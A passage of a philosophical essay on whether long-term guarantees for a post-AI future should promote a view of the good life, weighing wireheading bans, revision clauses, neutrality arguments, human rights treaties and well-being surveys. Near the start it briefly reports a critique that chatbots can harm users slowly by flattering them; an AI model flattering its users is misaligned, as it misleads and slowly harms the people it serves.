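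AI systems could be another supporting condition. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) complain that current safety work gives AI a "floor without ceiling", since a chatbot can obey every prohibition and still harm its users slowly, for example by flattering them. This is the perfectionist objection to thin floors, applied to software. The group, which includes employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants AI systems that are safe and also actively support human flourishing.

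They try to avoid paternalism by distinguishing guidance that users have agreed to from goals that others set for them. A man who wants to write a novel could tell his AI assistant to ask about his progress every evening and to refuse if he begs it to write a chapter. He might then do something difficult instead of only having the opportunity to do it. This is a promising way to turn capabilities into functionings, because he has chosen the pressure himself. But it only helps people who already want to live differently, and hardly anyone on an implant would ask for it.

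Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose between hedonism, desire theory, objective lists and perfectionism. They argue that the goods in these theories support each other, since virtues help people achieve their goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. That is often true of ordinary lives, but people in the pleasure world have happiness without the other goods, so a designer there would have to choose between the theories. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that such cases exist, and write that when values are in fundamental opposition, designing AI is "an inescapable exercise in normative choice".

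The rule about altering minds should cover only direct interventions such as implants, since even learning to read changes a mind permanently. It should also treat an implant as irreversible if the implant takes away a person's wish to remove it, unless regularly pausing the implant brings that wish back.

### Keeping the future open

The revision clause makes no promise about how people will live. It resembles what William MacAskill calls a *viatopia* in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), a state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill compares it to higher ground, where lost travellers can see their surroundings better even if they don't yet know where to go. A viatopia might have material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and ways to avoid war. It would also keep many futures possible and encourage people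 to reflect on their values.

MacAskill contrasts this with aiming for a particular ideal society, and with dealing only with the most urgent problems one by one. He thinks the second approach would leave people unable to set priorities as superintelligence arrives and they face many huge problems at once. For instance, it would not help them decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first.

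The unchanging world is a difficult case for the revision clause. Its people may change anything they like, so a clause that only forbids legal barriers to change would permit their world. MacAskill wants societies to cultivate both the ability and the motivation to reflect, and these people have lost the motivation. A stricter clause could require them to reflect, but genuine reflection, like friendship, probably can't be compelled. Schools can teach children to question their customs, and a government can hold regular public debates, but nobody can make the participants care about the answers.

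The clause also has to specify whether people may repeal it. If a majority can, one bad vote could end the protection for good, but if nobody can, the clause is itself a form of lock-in. MacAskill's conditions contain the same tension, since he wants both to keep options open and to have structures stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. A compromise is to make the clause very hard to repeal, for example by requiring large majorities in two successive generations.

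### How the clauses treat the three worlds

| Clause | Pleasure world | Idle world | Unchanging world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Forbidden | Permitted if games and crafts count as difficult achievements | Permitted, since people have friends, knowledge and work |
| Capability | Forbidden as it stands, but permitted after the repairs | Permitted, unless choosing between machines gives people too little control | Permitted |
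| Conditions | Forbidden as it stands, but permitted with good schools and reversible implants | Permitted if people have enough choirs, clubs and leagues | Permitted if schools teach that other ways of life are possible |
| Revision | Forbidden if implants leave people unable to want a change | Permitted while people can still take decisions back from the machines | Permitted, unless the clause requires the motivation to reflect |

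All four clauses can exclude the original pleasure world, but only the outcome clause clearly excludes the repaired version, and it does so by overruling what informed adults have repeatedly chosen.

The idle world mostly satisfies Nussbaum's list, though it may fall short on two capabilities. The first is practical reason, which she thinks should shape all the others. She thinks people who have good food but no say in planning their own nutrition are living like infants, and if machines plan everything in the idle world, its people are in that position. The second is taking an effective part in political decisions, and choosing which machines will govern may not be enough. But her list includes only the right to seek work, so it would not help the young woman who wanted patients to need her.

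None of the clauses clearly excludes the unchanging world. The outcome, capability and conditions clauses mostly concern individual lives, while that world's main fault, if it has one, is in its culture. A perfectionist could add a clause that promises new art and discoveries. Governments could keep a promise to fund composers, but nobody can promise that one of them will be as good as Mozart.

### What if the clause is wrong?

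Forethought's essay points out that philosophers and novelists since Plato have described ideal societies that look terrible to later readers, and MacAskill expects the same of any ideal society we design today. The AI researcher Nate Soares makes a similar argument in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, asking readers to imagine that the Romans had permanently fixed their moral views 2,000 years ago. Soares thinks any group that gains great power through AI should remove the immediate danger and then hand the larger decisions to a process that allows for moral growth.

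Some invented numbers show how much the chance of correcting a mistake matters. Suppose a permanent thick clause would make the future 20% better if its view of the good life is right and 50% worse if it is wrong. Its drafters are 60% confident that it is right. The expected effect is

0.6 × 20% − 0.4 × 50% = 12% − 20% = −8%.

The drafters should not adopt the clause, even though it is more likely to be right than wrong. With these stakes they would need to be more than about 71% confident. Now suppose that people will discover any error and repeal the clause after a twentieth of the future has passed, but will keep the clause if it is right. The expected effect becomes

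0.6 × 20% − 0.4 × 50% × 1/20 = 12% − 1% = +11%.

A clause that was too dangerous to make permanent is now well worth trying, and would still be if the drafters were only 12% confident in it.

This result assumes that benefits and harms build up evenly over time. It also assumes that a wrong clause leaves no damage after its repeal, which would be false if the clause had led people to alter their minds irreversibly. Most importantly, it assumes that later generations can tell a good clause from a bad one. If they dropped every clause after a twentieth of the future, the expected effect would be −0.4%, so an automatic end limits the loss but does not produce the gain. If they were equally likely to judge right and wrong clauses correctly, they would need to be correct about 64% of the time for the clause to break even.

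A wrong clause could also damage people's ability to recognise that it is wrong. A mistaken rule about education would shape the people who later review it, and they might have adapted their preferences to it. If they were certain to keep a good clause but might miss the fault in a bad one, they would need at least a 42% chance of repealing the bad clause for the expected effect to be positive. A thick clause is therefore safer alongside independent schools, free debate and communities that live by other rules, because these make errors easier to notice.

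### Giving promises an end date

One way to make sure people review a clause is to let it expire unless they renew it. Forethought recommends this for major new laws and institutions, and quotes a letter in which Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". The period could also depend on how much computation AI systems have done, in case AI speeds up change so much that a fixed number of years would be too long.

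A modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members started with interim agreements and began negotiating definitive ones after five years, which came into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first agreements were temporary. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 similarly provided for a review after 30 years. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* attributes this partly to the signatories' uncertainty about how valuable Antarctica's resources would be.

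The same paper warns that fixed terms have drawbacks. If one party has become much stronger by the end of the term, it can demand better conditions. Parties who see the end coming may also race to strengthen their position, which could break the agreement early. Renewal can also become a formality. In the unchanging world, people following Jefferson's rule would have renewed their constitution more than 500 times in ten thousand years, probably without reconsidering it.

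These drawbacks matter most for promises that protect the weak. If a ban on slavery lapsed every 19 years, people in danger of enslavement would have to win the argument again each generation, and they might be weakest when they most needed to win it. The underlying problem, as a commenter on Soares's post notes, is that leaving the future completely free means allowing people to be tortured. An end date therefore suits a clause about friendship or achievement much better than one about torture.

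### Do thin clauses run the same risk?

Most thin clauses probably risk less, though they can also be mistaken. If drafters are 99% sure that a ban on torture is right, and a mistaken ban would make the future 5% worse, the expected loss is 0.05%, compared with 20% for the thick clause. These numbers are also invented, but it is hard to think of a good future that a ban on torture would prevent.

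The specimen floor's first clause, "Humanity survives", is riskier, though it seems uncontroversial. Later generations might want to change themselves gradually into beings who are no longer human, and the clause, read literally, would require some of them to stay human. If the change would have been a great improvement, the clause could do as much damage as a mistaken theory of the good life.

A thin clause can also leave out people it should protect. Roman law generally shielded citizens from torture but allowed courts to torture slaves for evidence, so a Roman guarantee against torture would probably have covered only citizens. Even good wording can fail for centuries if people read it too narrowly. Nussbaum notes that people long failed to recognise a wife's right to refuse sex with her husband as part of bodily integrity. A modern ban on torture might similarly leave out animals or conscious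 AI systems.

This is an argument for letting later generations revise thin clauses too, under a rule that lets them extend a protection to people the drafters overlooked but makes it nearly impossible to withdraw one. The rule would not settle every case, because protecting one group can restrict another, and somebody has to judge whether a change is an extension. In the Roman case, though, it would have let reformers extend the ban on torture to slaves and made it very hard for a later emperor to take the protection away.

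## Is it fair to bind people to a view of the good life that they reject?

People who think a guarantee rests on a false idea of how to live can still object to it, even if it is carefully worded and includes a right of revision. A perfectionist might propose the clause "no irreversible wireheading", where *wireheading* means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain. A second clause might be "every child learns a demanding practice", such as an instrument, a craft, mathematics or a sport.

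The wireheading clause would stop Oskar, a convinced hedonist who has thought about it for years and wants an implant he will never wish to remove. The practice clause would bind Ruth and Daniel, who believe striving for excellence feeds vanity and want a simpler childhood for their daughter. All three are sincere and thoughtful, so telling them they are wrong may not be enough to justify overruling them.

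### What would neutrality forbid?

Many liberals think a state should be neutral between views of the good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several versions of this principle, called *state neutrality*. The strictest allows a state to promote the good only if the people under its authority consent. People who are not yet born cannot consent, so this version rules out any permanent guarantee that promotes a view of the good life.

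A looser version requires only a consensus in society. The encyclopedia's objection is that a state could then promote a religion that nearly everyone shares, which does not look neutral. By the same rule, the government of the pleasure world could advertise implants to the few people who refuse them.

Defenders of neutrality often judge a government's acts by how it justifies them. They think it should not appeal to views of the good life that people can reasonably dispute, but it may do things that happen to suit one way of life if it has a neutral reason. Some add that it must not favour one way of life even as a means to a neutral goal, for instance by promoting a religion to keep the peace. We therefore need to ask whether anyone can defend each clause of the guarantees without a disputed view of how to live.

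### Why should disagreement count?

Governments do not normally give way to people just because they disagree. But defenders of neutrality argue that much disagreement about the good life has respectable causes, which Rawls called the *burdens of judgement* in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Mang, in *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism*, lists six of them, and all six affect the dispute about implants:

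- The evidence is complex and conflicting, as the surveys about experience machines show.
- People who agree that pleasure and friendship both matter may weigh them differently.
- Concepts such as friendship and achievement are vague in hard cases.
- Experience shapes judgement, so someone who has been in pain for twenty years may see the implant differently from a healthy athlete.
- There are different kinds of considerations on both sides, which makes an overall verdict difficult.
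- People have to choose between values they cherish, and it is hard to set priorities.

Mang reconstructs the usual argument against perfectionism roughly as follows:

1. People can reasonably disagree about the good life.
2. A state owes every citizen respect when it justifies its use of power.
3. So it may not appeal to a view of the good life in that justification, at least on constitutional essentials and basic justice.
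4. Perfectionist policies always appeal to such a view.
5. So a state may not adopt them, at least on those matters.

Step 3 also depends on the idea that respecting people means offering them principles they can accept. The philosopher Charles Larmore defended this idea by arguing that people can think and act for reasons, so anyone who wants to coerce them should give a justification that appeals to their reason. In a divided society, that means arguing from common ground.

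The philosopher Jonathan Quong defended neutrality in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). In an interview with Marshall, *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, he explains that laws need to be justifiable only to "reasonable" people, meaning those who accept that citizens are free and equal, that society should be a fair system of cooperation, and that free people will go on disagreeing about the good life. Others keep the same basic entitlements, but a law can be legitimate without being justifiable to them.

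This theory suits a liberal democracy better than it suits a guarantee for all of humanity, which would bind many people who do not think everyone is free and equal. Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, points out that Rawls did not want the international order to press states into adopting liberal principles. Rawls might therefore accept only a thinner list for the whole world than for a single liberal country.

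### People disagree about justice too

The specimen floor also binds people who reject it. It guarantees everyone enough to live on, though some libertarians believe that taxing people to fund this is theft. It bans even voluntary slavery, which Nozick would have allowed. If it is fair to bind libertarians to these clauses, it is not obvious why it would be unfair to bind Oskar to a ban on irreversible wireheading. Philosophers call this the *asymmetry objection*: people reasonably disagree about justice as well as the good life, so neutralists have no good reason to let the state act on contested views of justice but not on contested views of the good life.

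Quong replies by distinguishing two kinds of disagreement. In a *justificatory* disagreement people share a standard for judging the question, and in a *foundational* one they do not. Fowler and Stemplowska retell his examples in *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* (2014). Tony thinks the Catholic Church should be allowed to refuse to ordain women because religious freedom matters so much, while Sara thinks equality of opportunity matters more in this case. Their disagreement is justificatory because each recognises the other's reason as a good one. Mike bases his view of recreational drugs on the word of God, while Sara is an atheist who thinks drug use cannot be wrong if it harms nobody else. Their disagreement is foundational because they share no standard for settling it.

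Quong argues that reasonable people's disputes about justice are always justificatory, because they by definition share the ideal of fair cooperation. If Sara loses a fair vote on ordination, she can accept the result because it rests on a value she holds. But she would have no reason she could recognise to accept a drug law based on Mike's religion. Quong thinks disputes about the good life often lack a shared value in this way.

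Fowler and Stemplowska ask how many values people must share for their political arguments to count as reasonable. If a general belief in freedom, equality and fairness is enough, Rob can hold that belief and still deny that privacy at work has any value. If Alice, who values it, wins a vote on the issue, Rob has to obey a law based on a value he rejects. But if people must share every value in the dispute, many ordinary political arguments no longer count as reasonable.

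Requiring only that people give the shared values a plausible weight doesn't help much. Most people on both sides of the abortion debate probably see some value in both a woman's control over her body and the life of the foetus, so they may disagree only about how to weigh the two. American judges share a constitution, yet a strict originalist gives no weight to a colleague's argument about which reading is morally best.

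In *An Argument For Anti-Perfectionism*, McDevitt (2016) agrees with Quong's conclusion but thinks Quong's reply to the objection depends on an idealised picture of citizens that he cannot justify. *A Defence of the Radical Version of the Asymmetry Objection* argues that people can reasonably dispute even the commitment to reciprocity that this kind of liberalism rests on.

These critics make a sharp difference between the two kinds of dispute hard to believe, but they do not show that thick clauses are fair. Gerald Gaus, another neutralist, draws the opposite lesson and wants laws about justice to meet the same demanding test. The two kinds of dispute may also differ in degree, since a society clearly needs a common rule about violence and property. Fowler and Stemplowska fairly reply that it may not need one about schools or health care, which many liberals also regard as matters of justice.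 But humanity has even less need for a single rule about music lessons.

### Respect for reason or for convictions?

Suppose a government openly favours a true view of the good life and explains its reasons. On one idea of respect, this treats dissenters well because it assumes they can follow an argument and change their minds. On another, the government must also respect people's current convictions, provided they reached them reasonably and hold them as part of who they are.

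Nussbaum defended the second idea in *Perfectionist Liberalism and Political Liberalism* (2011). She argued that such doctrines are "so deeply a part of people's search for the meaning of life" that a government that denigrates them treats believers as less than equal. She prefers a very low standard of reasonableness, which protects any view that comes from a person's effort to find meaning in life.

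In *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect*, Wall (2014) answers that an adequate account of respect must consider how well people reason. If people deserve respect because they can respond to reasons, it is odd to extend that respect to beliefs that ignore reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about belief in astrology, which Nussbaum's standard would protect and stricter standards would not. Her standard does have the practical advantage that no official has to judge how well anyone reasons.

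Respect for convictions gives Ruth and Daniel a strong complaint against the practice clause, because their dislike of striving is central to how they live. Parents who simply find violin practice tiresome would have a much weaker one. Respect for reason would let the government proceed once it had given Ruth and Daniel a sound argument. Oskar reasons carefully, so he has a strong complaint on either view. Respect for his reason would require the government to give him a sound argument that a life of bliss is worse than the alternatives, and no argument has yet forced hedonists to concede that.

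### Agreement for different reasons

Nussbaum thinks people can reach an *overlapping consensus* on her ten capabilities, agreeing on them as political principles for different moral or religious reasons. A ban on irreversible wireheading could attract such support. A Catholic might support it because people should keep the use of their free will, and a follower of Kant because people should always be able to set their own ends. But Oskar also accepts that everyone is free and equal, so he counts as reasonable in Quong's sense, and a consensus of all reasonable people would have to include him.

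Critics doubt that the capabilities could win such a consensus. *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?* notes that Nussbaum's capability for bodily integrity includes choice in reproduction, which Catholic teaching does not accept, and that the Puritans would have rejected her capability for play. It suggests treating her list as an account of what citizens need to live as free and equal people, and leaving the controversial details to public debate.

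Katzer argues that Nussbaum's list of capabilities supports liberal principles only if it relies on a strong idea of equal human dignity, which is a moral premise rather than a discovery about what is good for people. In *Political Liberal or Comprehensive Capabilities*, Johnson argues that Nussbaum should stop presenting her theory as neutral and openly defend the value of the capabilities. That would be more candid, but she would have to give up the claim that people with very different beliefs can all accept the list.

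The Puritan example also shows how much the effect of the practice clause depends on its wording. A Puritan who objected to compulsory theatre might welcome compulsory study of scripture, which is demanding. If the clause counted prayer, meditation and farm work as practices, Ruth and Daniel might accept it too, but it would then forbid little except an entirely idle childhood.

### Judgements that hardly anyone disputes

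The political philosopher Joseph Chan tries to avoid large theories of the good life. His *moderate perfectionism* allows a state to act on separate, widely accepted judgements, for example that close relationships are good for people. He compares John, who is wise and musical and has a good family and a few close friends, with Mark, a drug addict who gives up everything else for fleeting pleasures. Chan thinks that no reasonable person would deny that John's life is more worthwhile, and that people can see this without a complete philosophy.

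Quong objects that people may prefer John's life for different reasons, such as its pleasures or the Quran's ban on drugs. Fowler and Stemplowska reply that this cannot disqualify the judgement, since people also support fair cooperation for different reasons. The reply seems right, and it means that a few judgements about the good life have the same standing as many judgements about justice.

Mang defends Chan in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* (2013) by making the judgements more modest. Some hermits may not need company, and a few rock musicians and novelists may do their best work on hard drugs. So Mang claims only that relationships benefit "most, if not all" people, and that hard-drug addiction harms most, if not all. To be fair to the exceptions, the state should support many different valuable activities without forcing anyone into them. It would still tax people to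 pay for this, which Mang accepts is indirect coercion.

Gaus proposes a stricter test, on which a law is justified only if every rational and reflective citizen has a conclusive reason to accept it. Smokers and non-smokers all value health, but they disagree about whether the pleasure of smoking is worth the damage, so laws against smoking fail the test. The same reasoning would protect Oskar, who can agree that friendship is valuable and still prefer bliss.

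Moderate perfectionism gives only limited support to the wireheading clause. Much of Mang's case against hard drugs concerns organ damage, psychosis, overdoses and painful withdrawal, and the machines of the pleasure world could prevent all of these. The remaining objections are that addicts often cannot reason normally and lose touch with other people. These could justify public warnings and help for people who want to stop, but a ban is directly coercive, which Mang wants to avoid. A judgement about most people is also a weak basis for a rule that covers everyone.

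Mang counts compulsory education as directly coercive too, so on this approach "every child learns" would have to become "every child can take free lessons". Quong, though a neutralist, is more willing to compel children. He thinks overruling competent adults for their own good is presumptively wrong, but overruling young children is not, because they cannot yet pursue a plan of life. He would still want a neutral reason for the clause, such as the child's later ability to choose a life for herself, rather than the excellence of music.

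A government can fail to respect people without using force. Quong imagines one that hypnotises people so that they never think of watching bad films. It threatens nobody, but it interferes with people's lives more deeply than a fine would.

Even a moderate perfectionist has to decide which values count as widely shared. Chan wants the state to promote some Confucian values, such as filial piety, for reasons that non-Confucians can accept. Mang doubts that this is possible. Many people in the West value parental care and mutual respect but do not understand or endorse filial piety as Confucians do. A global guarantee would face this problem with almost every value that comes from one tradition.

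### Excellence as part of a fair society

Collis Tahzib makes a bolder argument in *A Perfectionist Theory of Justice* (2022). Rawls imagined an *original position*, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing what they will believe or what place in society they will have. Tahzib adds that these people want to flourish more rather than less, and know that some ways of life offer less flourishing than others. They would therefore fear becoming a drug addict, or someone like Rawls's man who counts blades of grass, and would want society to help them avoid such lives.

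According to Mang's *Perfectionism, Public Reason, and Excellences*, Tahzib's principles come in a fixed order, with equal basic liberties first and fair equality of opportunity second. Below these, Tahzib balances help for the worst-off against a principle that society should maintain conditions in which people can flourish.

Tahzib also defines a reasonable person as someone who accepts the value of moral, intellectual and artistic excellence, so someone who denies the value of art has no veto over museums. Tahzib recognizes that this looks like winning the argument by definition, and he defends the definition by arguing separately that society is "a fair striving for human flourishing between free and equal persons". Mang replies that if this argument works, the special definition adds nothing. Mang also points out that Tahzib needs the ordinary meaning of "reasonable" when he says that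 people can reasonably reject Christianity or Confucianism.

Laborde (2024), in *A perfectionist original position?*, doubts that basic liberties would be safe in Tahzib's theory. She imagines a cult whose members obey their leader in everything and kill themselves to prove their devotion. People who feared a life without flourishing might well vote to restrict such a cult's freedom to preach and assemble. Tahzib says religious liberty comes first, but Laborde thinks his version of the original position gives him no grounds for that claim.

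Her explanation of Rawls points to a better defence of the wireheading clause than any of the perfectionist ones. Rawls counted a liberty as basic if people need it to develop and use certain moral powers, including the power to form, revise and pursue their own view of the good. An irreversible implant destroys the power to revise, so a government could ban it to protect that power without judging whether bliss is a good life. Oskar can object that he has finished revising, and that he values the power only as a means to pleasure. But the ban would protect him as a citizen who may change his mind, and it would leave him free to use an implant that lets him reconsider and switch it off.

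Tahzib gives the practice clause more support, since learning mathematics or music develops the excellences he names. Mang worries that the ordering of the principles would postpone support for such learning indefinitely, because real societies always need more money to secure liberty and opportunity. That worry would matter less in a world where machines produce plenty. Ruth and Daniel could still object that they never agreed to think of society as a joint pursuit of excellence.

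### Neutral only between equals

Some perfectionists accept a limited form of neutrality. Under a principle that Wall formulated in 2010, a state that promotes the good should be neutral between ideals if they are open to its people, have followers among them, and cannot be ranked by reason. The state may still favour good ways of life over bad ones. For example, it could require every child to learn something difficult, but it should not prefer the piano to carpentry.

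Whether the clause could overrule Ruth and Daniel depends on how their ideal compares with a life of striving. Monks and nuns of many faiths have chosen simplicity over worldly accomplishment, and ranking their lives below a chess champion's would be hard to justify. If there is no rational way to rank the two ideals, the clause should allow an exemption.

Wireheading raises a further problem, because failing to rank two lives does not show that they cannot be ranked. Philosophers have not agreed on how much friendship and achievement a given amount of pleasure could replace. If there is no answer, Wall's principle requires neutrality between Oskar's ideal and its rivals. If there is an undiscovered answer, the principle permits the state to take a side without specifying which one. A cautious government would look for a neutral reason in either case.

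### People who never had a vote

A permanent clause is harder to justify to dissenters than an ordinary law. Rawls seems to have applied the demand for shared reasons only to constitutional essentials and basic justice. On that view, a parliament may be allowed to subsidise opera by majority vote, but a permanent clause for all of humanity would have to meet the demand. Quong applies the demand to every use of political power, so on his view both would have to meet it.

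Permanence does affect Quong's account of why losers should accept a result. When Sara loses the vote on ordination, she has taken part in a fair procedure and can try to win the next vote. People born under a permanent clause had no say in adopting it and can't vote to repeal it, so only the reasons for the clause can give them grounds to accept it.

Permanence also weakens the perfectionist's idea of respect. Suppose Ruth's great-granddaughter finds a decisive objection to the practice clause and persuades everyone alive. A permanent clause would stay in force anyway. Officials could still explain the reasons for it, but they would no longer be treating her as someone whose reasoning matters. Wall's restricted neutrality has a related gap, because it protects only ideals that already have followers. A clause could satisfy it and still be unfair to a way of life invented a thousand years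 from now.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin accepted that other people's examples and advice influence everyone, but he wanted this social environment to be "created organically by the decisions of millions of people". A founding generation that fixed part of every later childhood would take some of those decisions away. This is a good reason to leave the practice clause to ordinary laws that each community can change. A permanent guarantee could still promise children enough education to choose their own lives later, because the justification for that promise doesn't depend on any particular view of the good life.

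Thin clauses bind later generations too, but a ban on torture protects people's ability to object to anything, including the ban itself. The wireheading clause can be defended similarly, since people with irreversible implants would lose even the wish to object. Later generations should still be able to repeal that clause, in case it turns out to be a mistake.

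## How much do people actually agree about flourishing?

Whether a thick clause is fair to dissenters depends partly on how many there are. The drafters could exempt Oskar, Ruth and Daniel if they were the only people who objected, but they could not exempt a third of humanity.

People can agree about flourishing in several senses. They may accept the same *words* but understand them differently. They may accept the same *list* of goods, such as friendship and knowledge, but weigh them differently. They may share *priorities*, so that they would give up similar amounts of one good for another. And they may agree on *enforcement*, meaning who should secure these goods and what the enforcers may do to people who refuse them.

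### What governments have already promised

Governments have agreed on the wording before, when the UN General Assembly adopted the *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Some of its articles, such as the bans on slavery and torture, would fit into the specimen floor, but others are much thicker. Education should aim at "the full development of the human personality", and everyone has a right to enjoy the arts and share in scientific progress. Article 29 adds that people have duties to the community because their personalities can develop freely and fully only within it, which is close to Aristotle's reply to Lycophron.

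The abstainers were the Soviet Union, five other communist-ruled members, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Their best-known complaints were about other matters, such as the right to change one's religion, so hardly any government seems to have minded the passages about personality. But the UN then had only 58 members, and most of Africa was still under colonial rule.

The Declaration was not legally binding, but the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1966, turned the same aim into a treaty duty. In article 13, the parties agree to direct education to the full development of the human personality "and the sense of its dignity". The Covenant has 173 parties, according to Unratified's blog post *Sixty Years* (2026). Many of them were colonies in 1948, so their later consent partly makes up for their absence from the original vote.

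The Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) goes further. Its 196 parties, which include every UN member except the United States, agree that education should develop each child's talents and abilities "to their fullest potential". That is nearly the ideal of human-nature perfectionism. Similarly, the committee that monitors the 1966 Covenant called an educated and active mind "one of the joys and rewards of human existence" in a 1999 general comment.

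Almost every government has signed a statement that human development is good, and the treaties name education, culture, science and, for children, play as goods. But they don't rank these goods or say what a fully developed personality is like. The Soviet Union ratified the Covenant in 1973, and its 1977 constitution promised citizens ever more opportunity to develop their personalities, while its government imprisoned dissidents. Western governments used much the same words but meant something very different by them.

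### "Provided we are not asked why"

The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain famously explained how people with opposed beliefs could agree even this far. In a passage from *Man and the State* (1951), quoted in Angelus News' *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal*, he describes a meeting about human rights where someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list. The champions answered that they agreed on the rights "provided we are not asked why".

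Angelus News places this exchange at a session where delegates were drafting the Declaration. Lorenzini (2018), in *Jacques Maritain on Anti-Semitism and Human Rights*, instead connects the remark with a separate UNESCO consultation, which asked thinkers from many countries what human rights might rest on. They produced largely similar lists of rights but sometimes gave incompatible reasons for them.

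That consultation is weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than the story suggests. In The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018), the anthropologist Mark Goodale reports that UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 questionnaires in 1947 and received about sixty replies. It enclosed a list of rights, so it is less surprising that the respondents' own lists were similar. Some replies were scornful, including one from the British critic Herbert Read, who wrote that humanity was collectively savage and "not entitled to any human rights". Most members of the commission drafting the Declaration had apparently never heard of the survey, and the commission voted 8 to 4 against sending UNESCO's report to member states. In *Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale considers it implausible that the survey proved human rights to be universal.

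Maritain's remark still describes a real overlapping consensus, but people who agree for different reasons may disagree again when a new case comes up. Suppose a device could put a whole education into a child's brain overnight. Someone who values education for the knowledge would probably say that the child's personality was fully developed, while someone who values the patience and self-command that learning requires would say it was not. Rereading article 13 would not settle this, so they would have to argue about why education is good.

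A guarantee meant to last through the arrival of advanced AI would meet many cases like this. Maritain accepted that no list could be final, and according to Lorenzini, he thought every declaration of rights would need periodic rewriting.

### What have these clauses changed?

Under the Covenant, governments should work towards most of its rights as far as their resources allow and report on their progress, but some don't report. *Status of submission of reports by States parties* (2024), from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, explains that the UN Secretary-General notifies the committee at every session of the reports that states have failed to submit. According to Unratified, the committee has never reviewed the United States, because the country never ratified the Covenant.

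When reports do arrive, the committee can check the number of schools, the fees and the teachers' qualifications, but not how fully anyone's personality has developed. In practice, then, the thick aim depends on a more ordinary promise of schooling. Even that promise is easily broken. Afghanistan is a party to both treaties, and the Taliban have kept girls out of secondary school since 2021. UNESCO estimated that about 250 million children and teenagers worldwide were out of school in 2023. School enrolment has risen enormously since 1966, but it is hard to say how much of the rise the Covenant caused, because governments also wanted literate workers and soldiers.

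National courts can enforce such words more strictly, though not always in the way a perfectionist would hope. Germany's constitution of 1949 gives everyone a right to the free development of their personality. In 1989 a majority of the Federal Constitutional Court held that this right covered riding a horse in the woods, because the clause protects whatever people choose to do, however trivial. The court still upheld the local restrictions on riding. Judge Dieter Grimm dissented because he thought the clause should protect only conduct that matters to a person's development about as much as the other basic rights do, and that riding in the woods did not qualify.

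Under the majority's reading, judges don't have to decide which activities develop a person. But that reading also reduces a phrase with substantive ethical content to a right to do as one likes within the law, so the clause would cover using a pleasure implant as readily as taking a violin lesson.

Bhutan's 2008 constitution requires the state to strive for conditions that will enable the pursuit of "Gross National Happiness", an idea that one of the country's kings had promoted since the 1970s. Despite the name, the official index is closer to an objective list than to a measure of pleasure. Its nine domains include health, education, time use, community vitality and cultural diversity as well as psychological well-being. A person counts as happy if they reach a sufficient level in about two thirds of the indicators, by weight. The share who did so rose from 41% in 2010 to 48% in 2022.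 Living standards also improved over that period, as they did in many countries without such a clause, so the constitution may have contributed little to the rise.

Bhutanese officials also score draft policies for their effects on these domains. By one widely told account, most members of the planning commission favoured joining the World Trade Organization until they scored the proposal, and most then opposed it. If that account is true, the idea of Gross National Happiness changed at least one important decision.

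But Bhutan also shows that a country can seem to agree about the good life partly because the people who disagreed no longer live there. Cultural preservation is one of the pillars of Gross National Happiness. Around 1990, long before the constitution, the government imposed the dress and language of the Buddhist north on the whole country, and roughly 100,000 Nepali-speaking residents, about a sixth of the population, fled or were forced out.

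### What do philosophers think?

Philosophers argue about well-being for a living, so one might expect them to agree less than governments do. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, invited 7,685 of them to take a survey in late 2020, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. About 970 answered a question on well-being:

| View of well-being | Share who accepted it or leaned towards it |
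|---|---|
| Objective-list theory | 53% |
| Desire theory | 19% |
| Hedonism, or the view that only experiences matter | 13% |
| Other answers | 20% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because philosophers could endorse more than one view. Of about 1,640 respondents, 77% said they would not enter the experience machine and 13% said they would.

A small majority of these philosophers therefore favour the kind of theory on which a contented person can still have a poor life, which supports the first step of the perfectionist argument. But they agreed only that there is a list, since the question did not ask what belongs on it. Their other answers suggest that they would find it hard to agree on its contents. For example, they split almost evenly over whether aesthetic value is objective (44%) or subjective (41%). A perfectionist who thinks the unchanging world has lost something because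 no one there composes new music would probably want aesthetic value to be objective.

The survey also did not ask whether governments should promote the good life. Its sample was narrow, with more than half the respondents working in the United States, and Bourget and Chalmers left out questions from non-Western traditions because too few of the people they surveyed would have been familiar with them.

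### Happy, meaningful or interesting?

Psychologists have asked wider groups what makes a life good. Laura King and Christie Napa, in *What Makes a Life Good?* (1998), showed 104 American students and 264 other adults a questionnaire that a stranger had supposedly filled in about their job. The answers varied in how happy, meaningful and wealthy they made the stranger's life look. Happiness and meaning each made a life more desirable to both groups, while wealth mattered much less. These respondents, at least, thought there was more to a good life than happiness.

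In *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness* (2020), Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues asked participants in nine countries to choose their ideal life from three options: a happy life, a meaningful life or a *psychologically rich* one, full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees the world. The happy life was the most popular in every country. Only about 7% to 17% of participants, depending on the country, chose the psychologically rich life.

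These answers are relevant to the unchanging world, which offers happiness and meaning but little novelty. Most people would apparently give up novelty first, but a substantial minority would not, and more people seem to miss it in hindsight. When the same researchers asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans how their lives would have differed without their greatest regret, 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said theirs would have been psychologically richer.

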